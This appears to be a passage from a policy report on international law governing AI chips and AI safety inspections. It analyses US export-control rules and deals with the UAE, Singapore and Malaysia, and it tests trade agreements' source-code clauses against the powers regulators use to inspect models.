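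Surabhi Ranganathan, an international lawyer at Cambridge, questioned the usual assumption that states create these conflicts by accident. Her *Strategically Created Treaty Conflicts and the Politics of International Law* (2014) examines conflicts that governments created deliberately to change a regime they disliked. From 2002, for instance, the United States signed about a hundred bilateral agreements in which its partners promised not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Many of them had already joined the court's statute, which requires them to cooperate with the court.

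Her account of the seabed shows the tactic can work. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed deep-sea minerals under an international authority. The United States and several allies objected and made separate mining arrangements among themselves. In 1994 states rewrote the mining rules in an agreement that met many of the objections, and they specified that it would prevail over the convention's original rules.

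Law still shaped what these governments did. The United States defended its surrender agreements by citing Article 98 of the court's statute, which limits surrender requests that would conflict with certain other agreements. European governments disputed that reading. A state under pressure to sign could use these arguments about compatibility to ask for narrower wording.

A similar tactic would be easy to use with chips. B might ask A for an alignment clause because it expects the clause to make A's promise to C unworkable, then add C to its restricted list a few months later. Article 30 gives the same result whether or not B planned this. C can hold A responsible for the missing servers but has no claim against B under either treaty.

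## Testing promises of compute access against national export law

A promise of chips can fail even if it conflicts with no other promise. The president or minister who makes it rarely issues the licences. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues them and can change its rules in a day. Congress can rewrite the statute under which BIS works, and a court can find that a statute never gave the President the power used to make a deal.

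In 2023, BIS let several foreign chipmakers bring most American equipment and software into their plants in China without individual licences. In August 2025, it withdrew this privilege and gave them 120 days to obtain licences, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand or upgrade them. A chipmaker that had planned an upgrade had no agreement to enforce, because the privilege was a national rule that BIS could change alone.

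### Why national law is no excuse

Suppose State A promises State B 50,000 chips by treaty, and A's parliament then bans the export. National law requires A's customs officers to obey the ban. But the treaty still binds A under international law, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not let A use the ban as an excuse, so A must compensate B.

Article 46 makes one narrow exception, allowing a state to disown a treaty if its consent violated a fundamental national rule about who may conclude treaties and the violation was obvious to any state acting in good faith. Nigeria tried a version of this argument against Cameroon, saying that Nigeria's head of state had signed a 1975 boundary declaration without the approval its constitution required. The ICJ rejected the argument in 2002, holding that states have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional developments. An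 export ban would not meet the Article 46 test because it concerns which goods may leave the country, not who may conclude treaties.

Article 27 reflects customary law, so the rule binds the United States too. In 2004 the ICJ ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because American authorities had failed to inform them promptly of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts could not enforce the ICJ's judgment without a statute from Congress, and that the President could not order Texas to comply. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. Five months later the ICJ found that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution, even though the American courts had applied American law correctly.

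In the United States, a treaty that courts can apply directly has the same rank as a federal statute, so the later of the two prevails. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld an act excluding Chinese labourers even though it contradicted earlier treaties with China. An executive agreement that the President makes alone is weaker. A later statute overrides it, but it probably cannot override an earlier statute. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on seed potatoes because the agreement bypassed a procedure Congress had set for restricting imports. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds, so the question is not fully settled.

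The main statute for chips is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It gives the executive branch wide discretion, so a President can usually keep a promise by having BIS change its rules. The same discretion makes the promise easy to undo. The act exempts BIS from the normal duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before the rule takes effect, so a foreign buyer may get no warning. It also largely rules out ordinary lawsuits against BIS's decisions.

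### The tariff ruling of February 2026

Several trade deals relied on tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency statute, which lets the President "regulate" imports. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute does not authorise tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress.

Some of the promises that partners had made in return for relief from these tariffs concerned chips and export controls. The ruling did not put the United States in breach, because charging no tariff satisfies a promise to charge no more than 19%. The partners, however, had made concessions to avoid tariffs that the President had no power to impose. They still had some reason to bargain, because Trump announced a temporary replacement under another statute on the day of the ruling.

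A partner that had signed a treaty could not treat its own promises as cancelled. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a fundamental change of circumstances can end a treaty only if those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997 the ICJ rejected this plea from Hungary, which had used it to justify abandoning a dam project agreed with communist Czechoslovakia. A partner that promised to match American export controls must do the same things after the ruling as before, so the plea would probably fail. The partner would do better to use the treaty's withdrawal clause or ask for new terms.

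The EU-US joint statement of August 2025 is not a treaty, so the European Union has more freedom but less protection. Besides a tariff ceiling, the statement included the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion worth of AI chips and its plan to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. Once those were in place, the United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports. The European Commission understood this as guaranteed access, but the United States promised only to try, and only after the EU adopted the requirements.

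### The UAE's chips, from announcement to licence

On 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus there, which the Emirati company G42 would build. According to a White House fact sheet, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, which amounts to a loose alignment clause. The governments do not appear to have published the framework agreement.

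The best-known figure comes from Reuters, which cited unnamed sources in reporting a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country.

Few chips were shipped for months. In autumn 2025 American newspapers reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding back licences until the UAE finalised its promised investments. In October Bloomberg reported that the first licences had gone to American companies, not G42. In November the Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the annual share Reuters had reported for G42.

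Because the framework is unpublished, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the delay was justified. The US was entitled to wait if the framework made licences conditional on investment, but the UAE had a fair complaint if the framework promised licences first.

BIS eased the rules on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, BIS's most favoured group. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* reports that the group includes NATO countries and that the UAE is its only member outside the multilateral export-control regimes. In its press release, BIS linked the change to the May 2025 framework and noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

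BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) considered it an overstatement to call the chips "licence-free", as many reports did. The exemption for agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Everyone who will use the chips must be exempt, so a sale to G42 on behalf of a non-exempt Emirati bank would still need a licence.

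G42's and Core42's exemptions expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said the two will have to apply for approval if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on other companies' applications to join the list. BIS also said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company, but it remains free to refuse them.

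| | Official documents | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 (November 2025); no figure in the July 2026 rule | 500,000 chips a year |
| Recipients | Government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | One-fifth for G42, the rest for American companies |
| What the UAE gives | Matching investment and closer security rules | Licences delayed until the investments were firm |
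| Effect of July 2026 | Licence requirement kept, with exemptions by name | "Licence-free" access |

The UAE can rely fairly safely on what the official documents grant, as long as BIS does not change its rule, but it cannot rely on 500,000 chips a year.

Saudi Arabia also began with large announcements in May 2025. That November the Commerce Department gave Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, a ceiling of 35,000 GB300 equivalents, the same as G42's. But Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the status the UAE later received. Saudi buyers therefore still depend on individual licences, although BIS officials start from a presumption of approval.

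### The rules of January and November 2026

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200. The conditions came five weeks later in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had started from a *presumption of denial*, meaning that they refused applications unless there was a strong reason not to. For the H200 and similar or weaker chips, they now decide case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

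- no customer in the United States will wait longer for chips because of the sale;
- the chips' production will not take factory capacity away from American customers;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, if only by sampling it.

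If American customers have received 200,000 of a given chip, Chinese buyers can receive at most 100,000. The change also covers only exports from the United States. Shipping an H200 to China from a warehouse in Singapore would be a re-export, which officials still review with a presumption of denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the US raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time. China therefore received a chance to apply, but the terms could leave very few chips available in a year of strong American demand. Beijing's own limits on H200 purchases could reduce the number further.

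BIS released the restrictive November rule on the 16th. It took effect three days later as an *interim final rule*, which means BIS enforces it while still accepting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences that BIS had already declined to enforce.

One part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS each month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor cannot.

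Another part concerns rented computing and applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, BIS's measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 H200s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also need new authorisation if the operator starts using them for such customers.

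This affects the UAE too, because the July exemptions do not override BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users, including the one added by the November rule. G42 can receive chips without a licence, but it would need permission before renting a thousand H200s to a Chinese company.

News reports are a poor guide to details like these. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the 90 days apply to data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese and similar companies and want to continue. Shipments already on their way had only 30 days to arrive under the old rules. A buyer who relied on the news report might have missed the 30-day deadline.

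BIS may also have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. A challenger could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had the power. *Learning Resources* shows that the Supreme Court will sometimes read an economic statute narrowly against the President. But BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips, and that it has long restricted how they are used after export. The limits on lawsuits also make a challenge difficult. Until a court rules, data centres would be wise to comply.

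### Was a promise to Singapore broken?

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, BIS put Singapore on the list of five countries. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, the Commerce Department's reason was that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might reach prohibited users.

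US officials particularly had in mind Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer. US authorities were investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need special licences to supply. Applications to supply them are likely to fail.

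Singapore's large share of Nvidia's billings is weak evidence of smuggling, though this does not clear Megaspeed. The country accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, a figure that the Ministry of Trade and Industry addressed in its February 2025 *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips*. Many international companies pay through their Singapore offices and have the chips delivered elsewhere. Chips physically shipped to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*.

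In a joint statement on 17 November, reported in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the new controls and exploring how to secure "trusted access" for local companies. They did not accuse the United States of breaking a promise. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on data centres, as Singapore had done at Megaspeed in June 2025, but said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

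Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry had already told parliament, in *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, that Singapore's law follows the major multilateral regimes and that the American chip controls are unilateral. Cooperation has also been uneven in the other direction. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reported digital minister Josephine Teo as saying that the American server maker Supermicro had given little help to Singapore's own Megaspeed investigation.

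Teo met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to a Singapore government statement carried by HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. A week later Wong said the two governments were working on a mechanism through which the US could do its own enforcement, The Straits Times reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

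A licence requirement is compatible with Pax Silica's non-binding promise to "endeavor" to provide access, as long as BIS approves reputable buyers reasonably quickly. The San Francisco Declaration promises even less. On present evidence, the United States has failed to meet an expectation but has not broken either promise. Singapore could reasonably change its view if BIS refused or delayed licences for companies that had passed American checks.

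The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a much older treaty, gives Singapore a better legal argument. Article XI bars WTO members from restricting exports to one another through licences or quotas. Article XXI makes exceptions for security, including action a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests during an emergency in international relations. The United States insists that each member alone decides when this exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed with that position since 2019, and in 2022 one rejected an American security defence of steel tariffs. The US appealed, and because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the case, the ruling never became binding. Singapore probably could not get an enforceable ruling on chips either, and its conciliatory statements suggest that it prefers to negotiate for licences.

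Kevin Chen, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, argued more pessimistically in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips at its partners' expense. Israel's experience supports this. It is also a founding signatory of Pax Silica, yet Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) found that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the November rule's "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The UAE, meanwhile, kept its exemptions. So far, being on BIS's list of exempt recipients has protected a partner's access more than signing a declaration has.

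### What Congress may change

Chen expects Congress to pass stricter chip legislation and lists several candidates. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are going before receiving approval. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip exports. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority over rented computing.

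None of the three was law at the start of December 2026. On 3 December, the Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that Congress was weighing stricter controls in its annual defence bill. Lawmakers often attach other measures to that bill because it passes every year. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

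The AI Overwatch Act would matter most for the UAE, because the President can promise that BIS will approve a shipment but not how Congress will vote on it.

### A checklist for access promises

Before relying on a promise of chips, a government can check five things:

1. **Quantity.** Look for a number, a type of chip and a delivery date. "Up to 35,000" is a ceiling, and a seller that delivers 5,000 has respected it. A campus of five gigawatts is a measure of electricity. The buyer should also look for caps in national rules, such as the January limit of half of American sales.
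2. **Licence condition.** Find out whether the exporter already has a licence, whether the buyer is exempt, or whether somebody still has to apply. If an application is necessary, check whether officials start from approval or denial and how long they may take. Exemptions can expire, as G42's will in April 2027.
3. **End-user limits.** Compare the list of permitted users with the customers the data centre needs to pay its costs. A Singaporean operator planning to rent a large share of its chips to Chinese companies could need permission both to import them and to serve those customers.
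4. **Change-of-law clause.** This sets out what happens if a party's national law changes after signature. It might protect shipments already ordered, or require the parties to renegotiate. Without one, a state that has promised chips by treaty normally remains responsible if its new law stops them. Under a non-binding arrangement, the buyer bears the loss.
5. **Remedy.** Ask what the buyer can do if the chips do not arrive. Under a treaty it may be able to claim compensation, though it needs an agreed court or tribunal to enforce the claim. Otherwise its main leverage is whatever it has not yet handed over. The UAE could slow its matching investments, while Singapore has already signed both declarations.

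## Checking AI safety inspections against trade and confidentiality clauses

A government may want to inspect the foreign AI models it lets into its market, but its trade agreements may forbid some inspections. Suppose State A passes a law that bars developers from selling a large model until inspectors have read its source code. A's safety ministry regards this as an ordinary product check, but its trade ministry has already promised State B that A will never require access to source code as a condition for selling B's software. Few negotiators look for this conflict, because the promise is usually in a digital trade chapter that does not mention AI.

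*Source code* is a program as programmers write it, in a language such as Python, before it is translated into instructions a computer can run. Exporting countries began to protect it in trade agreements because some governments, notably China's, had made foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. The Software Freedom Law Center's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) attributed the clause in the Trans-Pacific agreement to Japan, which had proposed similar words in separate talks on services. The United States and the EU later put such clauses into agreements with partners that nobody suspected of forcing such transfers. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) explains that they regard the clause as best practice and hope its spread will help them in later negotiations.

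The Biden administration withdrew US support for such proposals at the WTO in 2023, saying countries needed room to debate their own rules on source code. The Trump administration included a source-code clause in the 2025 US agreement with Malaysia.

### How the four clauses differ

**The Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP)** has members that include Japan, Canada, Singapore, Malaysia and, since 2024, the United Kingdom. Article 14.17 bars members from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software from another member. The ban covers only mass-market software and exempts software used for critical infrastructure.

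The article lets a government require that code be modified to comply with its laws, but it does not expressly let a regulator demand code for an investigation. The Software Freedom Law Center read the article as exempting disclosure needed for regulatory compliance. Irion's reading, that a government may order a change but may not demand to see the code, fits the wording better.

**The US-Mexico-Canada agreement (USMCA)** has a wider ban. Article 19.16, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, drops both of those limits and protects any "algorithm expressed in that source code". An algorithm here means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. However, a regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action,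 or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

**The EU-Singapore agreement**, in force since February 2026, gives inspectors the most freedom. Article 11 of its text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026), contains the usual ban, but authorities may demand code "either prior to or following" a sale to enforce laws with legitimate public aims. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those aims. The exception omits the word "specific" and also covers conformity assessment bodies, which check that a product meets legal requirements, including private ones that exercise powers delegated by a government.

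**The US-Malaysia agreement** restricts only Malaysia. Under Article 3.4 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia may not make American companies provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there. The exception for regulators follows the American wording in the USMCA and mentions only source code and algorithms, although the ban covers far more. The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date.

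Each clause covers only companies from the agreement's other parties. Malaysia's promise protects American developers directly, and so do Canada's and Mexico's under the USMCA. The EU has no comparable treaty with the United States, so an American developer selling in Europe cannot rely on the EU-Singapore clause just because it has customers in Singapore. It might be able to if a subsidiary in Singapore owned the software.

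### What EU inspectors may demand

The EU AI Act gives access to three kinds of inspector, on different conditions.

National market surveillance authorities check *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 74 gives them access to the documentation and the datasets used for training and testing. They may see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have found other tests insufficient.

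Notified bodies, which are often private companies, assess some high-risk systems before they are sold. Under Annex VII, they can examine the trained model and its parameters, but only as a last resort and on a reasoned request.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. It may demand access through an *application programming interface* (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, or by other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

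All three powers fit the EU-Singapore exception fairly well. The use of outside experts is the weakest point because Article 11 does not name them, but they would be acting for a regulator that it does cover. Canada would have more trouble under the USMCA if it copied the AI Act. A reasoned request about one system looks like a "specific" examination. But a private assessor is not clearly a "regulatory body", so a duty to give it code before sale might breach Article 19.16.

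### Four inspections tested against the texts

The verdicts below assume that the inspecting state is bound by the clause and the developer comes from a protected country.

| Inspection | CPTPP | USMCA | EU-Singapore | US-Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine testing before release, using only the model's answers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |
| Routine testing before release, reading the source code | Barred for mass-market software, unless a general or security exception applies | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed |
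| Access to model weights | Disputed, probably allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Barred as a condition for doing business |
| Request for source code after an incident | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passing test results, without code, to a foreign safety institute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

**Routine testing before release.** The clauses restrict what governments require, so they do not affect tests that developers accept voluntarily. The British and American safety institutes have mostly relied on voluntary tests. Compulsory tests are often compatible with the clauses too. For example, evaluators typically test whether a model can help with a cyberattack by sending it many prompts through an API and scoring its answers.

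Irion argues that source-code clauses also protect APIs, because programmers write those in source code. This is less persuasive than the rest of her case, since an inspector can use an interface without reading the code behind it. The Malaysian clause is more of a problem for inspections, because a model is plainly "a particular technology". Malaysia could answer that the clause's list ends with "other proprietary knowledge", which suggests that it is meant to protect companies' secrets, and that a model's answers reveal few of those.

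Whether the USMCA lets inspectors read code before release depends on the word "specific" in its source code exception. Public Citizen (2025) argues that regulators can obtain code only after opening an investigation, and so only after somebody has been harmed. Regulators may also struggle to justify an investigation without seeing the code first. Irion similarly reads the exception as limited to individual cases after release.

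But the text lists "inspection" and "examination" separately from "investigation", and neither ordinarily requires harm or suspicion. A Canadian regulator that opened an examination of one named model for stated reasons would have a good argument. A law requiring every developer to deposit its code before launch would be much harder to defend.

**Access to model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Inspectors may want them to study how the model reaches its answers, or to retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Retraining a copy this way shows what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

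Whether model weights count as source code is unclear. A study on the website of Martin Schirdewan (2025), a left-wing member of the European Parliament, argues that they do, because definitions of open-source AI include parameters as well as code. But the best-known of those definitions, from the Open Source Initiative, lists code and parameters as separate components, which suggests that parameters are not code. Weights are also probably not source code in the ordinary sense, since nobody writes them in a programming language.

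It is less clear whether the USMCA's reference to algorithms covers model weights. The clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in" source code, and developers normally store weights in a separate file. However, a model does follow a defined sequence of steps, and its weights determine the result. The three governments could settle the question. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review, although it found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text.

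Whether weights count as source code makes little difference under the EU-Singapore agreement, because the exception covers them if they do and the ban doesn't apply if they don't. It matters a great deal in Malaysia, where the ban almost certainly covers weights as "proprietary knowledge" but the exception for investigations covers them only if they are source code or an algorithm. Deciding that weights are neither would therefore help an inspector in Canada but hinder one in Malaysia. Malaysia could still demand access to software used in critical infrastructure, as far as it needs this to keep the infrastructure working, or ask for weights when it buys a system for its own use.

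The exceptions in the USMCA and the US-Malaysia agreement best fit **a request after an incident**, at least for source code. Irion gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars cheated in emissions tests. During the US investigation, American academics found the section of code responsible. The CPTPP has no such exception, but a one-off order after a sale is arguably not a *condition* for the sale. That argument is weaker if the regulator can withdraw the product from the market when the developer refuses.

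A CPTPP government could then turn to the agreement's general exceptions, which allow some measures necessary to protect life or enforce safety laws. It could also use the security exception in Article 29.2 of the *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016), which covers measures that the government itself considers necessary for its essential security. That exception would fit an incident in which an AI system helped with a biological weapon much better than one in which a chatbot gave biased hiring advice.

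**Passing results abroad.** None of the four bans applies to a report that one government sends to another. But if the report contains code obtained under the USMCA or Malaysian exception, the safeguards against unauthorised disclosure matter. Under both texts, the company makes its code available "to the regulatory body", which is a poor basis for sending it to a foreign institute without the developer's consent.

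### Whether the exceptions are enough

Trade officials and industry groups say the exceptions leave regulators enough freedom. The European Commission assured Parliament in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) that regulators and conformity assessment bodies can still obtain code under the Singapore agreement, and that the right to regulate AI remains fully intact. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, calls the USMCA's digital rules durable and flexible, and notes that other countries have copied them in agreements among themselves. The think tank ITIF, in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), counts the protection of source code and algorithms among the USMCA's most important commitments.

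The Commission is largely right about the Singapore text, which explicitly addresses most of the objections. CCIA's argument is weaker, because the fact that many trade negotiators have adopted a clause is little evidence that safety inspectors can work with it.

Critics doubt that a government can rely on general exceptions or on a declared "right to regulate". According to BEUC's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), governments have succeeded with the WTO's general exceptions in only two of about 48 cases, partly because they must show that no less restrictive measure would do. Schirdewan's study adds that a partner can still bring a claim even if the agreement reaffirms the right to regulate, as Article 3 of the Singapore agreement does.

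The count of 48 cases is a good reason not to depend on the general exceptions, though a CPTPP government might have to. It is weak evidence about the exceptions written into the source-code clauses, which do not include the same necessity test. Malaysia has less to rely on, because the footnote confirming its right to regulate belongs to a different article, on discrimination against American digital products, and the agreement has no general exceptions of its own. It only recognizes the parties' WTO rights.

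A trade clause can also affect a safety law before anyone brings a claim. Irion obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to a news report, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, they show that the Commission's trade department made several requests about the draft AI Act, and that a digital trade agreement led to narrower access to source code for authorities and outside auditors. This is the best evidence for the critics' worry. The Commission's assurance that the AI Act fits the EU's trade agreements may be true partly because officials narrowed the Act to comply with them.

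*AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford, 2024) warned against fixing trade rules before anyone knows what effective auditing of complex AI systems will require. That is sensible advice for negotiators, because a treaty is much harder to amend than a testing manual. The European Parliament has since asked for trade agreements that "preserve the technical access needed by regulators to enforce the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*.

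No tribunal appears to have ruled on any of the four clauses. Some members of the European Parliament wanted the EU's Court of Justice to examine the Singapore agreement first, but Parliament approved it without asking for the court's opinion. The digital-rights group EDRi regretted this in *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*. A panel could still interpret the clause if the EU or Singapore brought a dispute.

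The US-Malaysia agreement creates no tribunal. If the United States decided that a Malaysian inspection broke Article 3.4, it could act under its own law after trying to consult Malaysia "when practicable". Malaysia would therefore be wise to ask how the United States reads the clause before making access to model weights compulsory.

### What safety institutes may tell each other

Developers give safety institutes early access to models in confidence, but foreign institutes expect to hear about serious risks. The institutes' published documents suggest they anticipated this conflict.

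When Britain and the United States signed their memorandum in April 2024, they announced plans for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. In November 2024, an international network of institutes ran its first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. Neither the planned test nor the exercise required a developer to share secrets.

That August, the US institute had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It did not publish the agreements with the announcement, but it said it would work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety, so both developers knew that a foreign institute would be involved. The two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of 2024. With the developers'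 cooperation, the institutes could keep both sets of promises.

Confidentiality normally prevails unless the developer consents to disclosure. The US-UK technology memorandum limits cooperation to what national law allows, and the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets unless another law authorises it. An American official's refusal to send the UK government a developer's secret training methods is therefore consistent with the memorandum.

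Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, if they have an arrangement with those countries that guarantees adequate confidentiality and the exchange complies with relevant trade agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them, so it may not qualify. The EU's AI Office could still discuss general test methods with the Institute.

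Suppose State A's AI safety institute agrees with a developer to keep its findings confidential for 90 days, then finds that the developer's model gives dangerous help with a virus. If State A's promise to tell State B about serious risks appears only in a non-binding memorandum, State A can honour the contract without breaching a binding commitment to State B. It may even be able to warn State B in general terms, if the contract protects technical details but not the existence of a risk. A binding duty to report incidents would be harder to reconcile with the confidentiality agreement.

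If a treaty requires A to notify B within 48 hours, A's contract with the developer does not excuse a failure to do so, because the contract is binding under national law. A must then either notify B and perhaps owe the developer damages, or stay silent and breach the treaty.

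## Two states with commitments to both Washington and Beijing

Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 and helped found WAICO nine months later. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Malaysia accepted detailed duties towards Washington, some of which could clash with its promises to China and its neighbours. Kazakhstan signed a declaration of shared aims, so it has fewer duties to break, but also less to rely on if Washington stops regarding it as a partner.

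### What Malaysia promised the United States

Malaysia signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* to hold the American tariff on its goods at 19%. The deal exempted semiconductors and more than 1,700 other items, according to Malay Mail (2026). In return Malaysia accepted duties that mostly run one way. These could affect chips or its dealings with China:

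- **Matching import restrictions (Article 5.1).** If the United States restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. The purpose is to address a "shared" security concern.
- **Export controls (Article 5.2).** Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also stop its companies from *backfilling*, which means selling to a buyer whom American companies may no longer supply. It makes a softer promise to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies and people on American blacklists.
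- **New agreements with others (Articles 3.3 and 5.3).** Malaysia must consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If it signs a new bilateral free-trade or preferential agreement that does so, and talks fail, the United States may end the deal and restore an earlier tariff.
- **Services (Article 2.7).** Whatever Malaysia promises another country about trade in services, now or later, it also owes the United States. Promises to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are exempt.
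- **Final terms (Articles 7.2, 7.4 and 7.5).** The agreement takes effect only after both governments confirm that their legal procedures are complete. Each side may respond to a breach under its own law, and may add tariffs for security reasons at any time. Either can leave on 180 days' notice.

Malaysia received no firm promise of compute access in exchange. Washington "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers export controls if it decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security. If BIS refused a chip licence to a Malaysian data centre, there would therefore be no grounds for complaint under the agreement.

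The phrase "in force" in Article 5.2 has no date attached, and it more naturally refers to US export controls as they change over time. On that reading, once the agreement is in force, each new American export rule would add to what Malaysia has to do. Malaysia could argue that the phrase covers only the controls that existed when the two leaders signed in October 2025. But "all" controls would be an odd description of a fixed list, and both governments knew how often BIS changes its rules.

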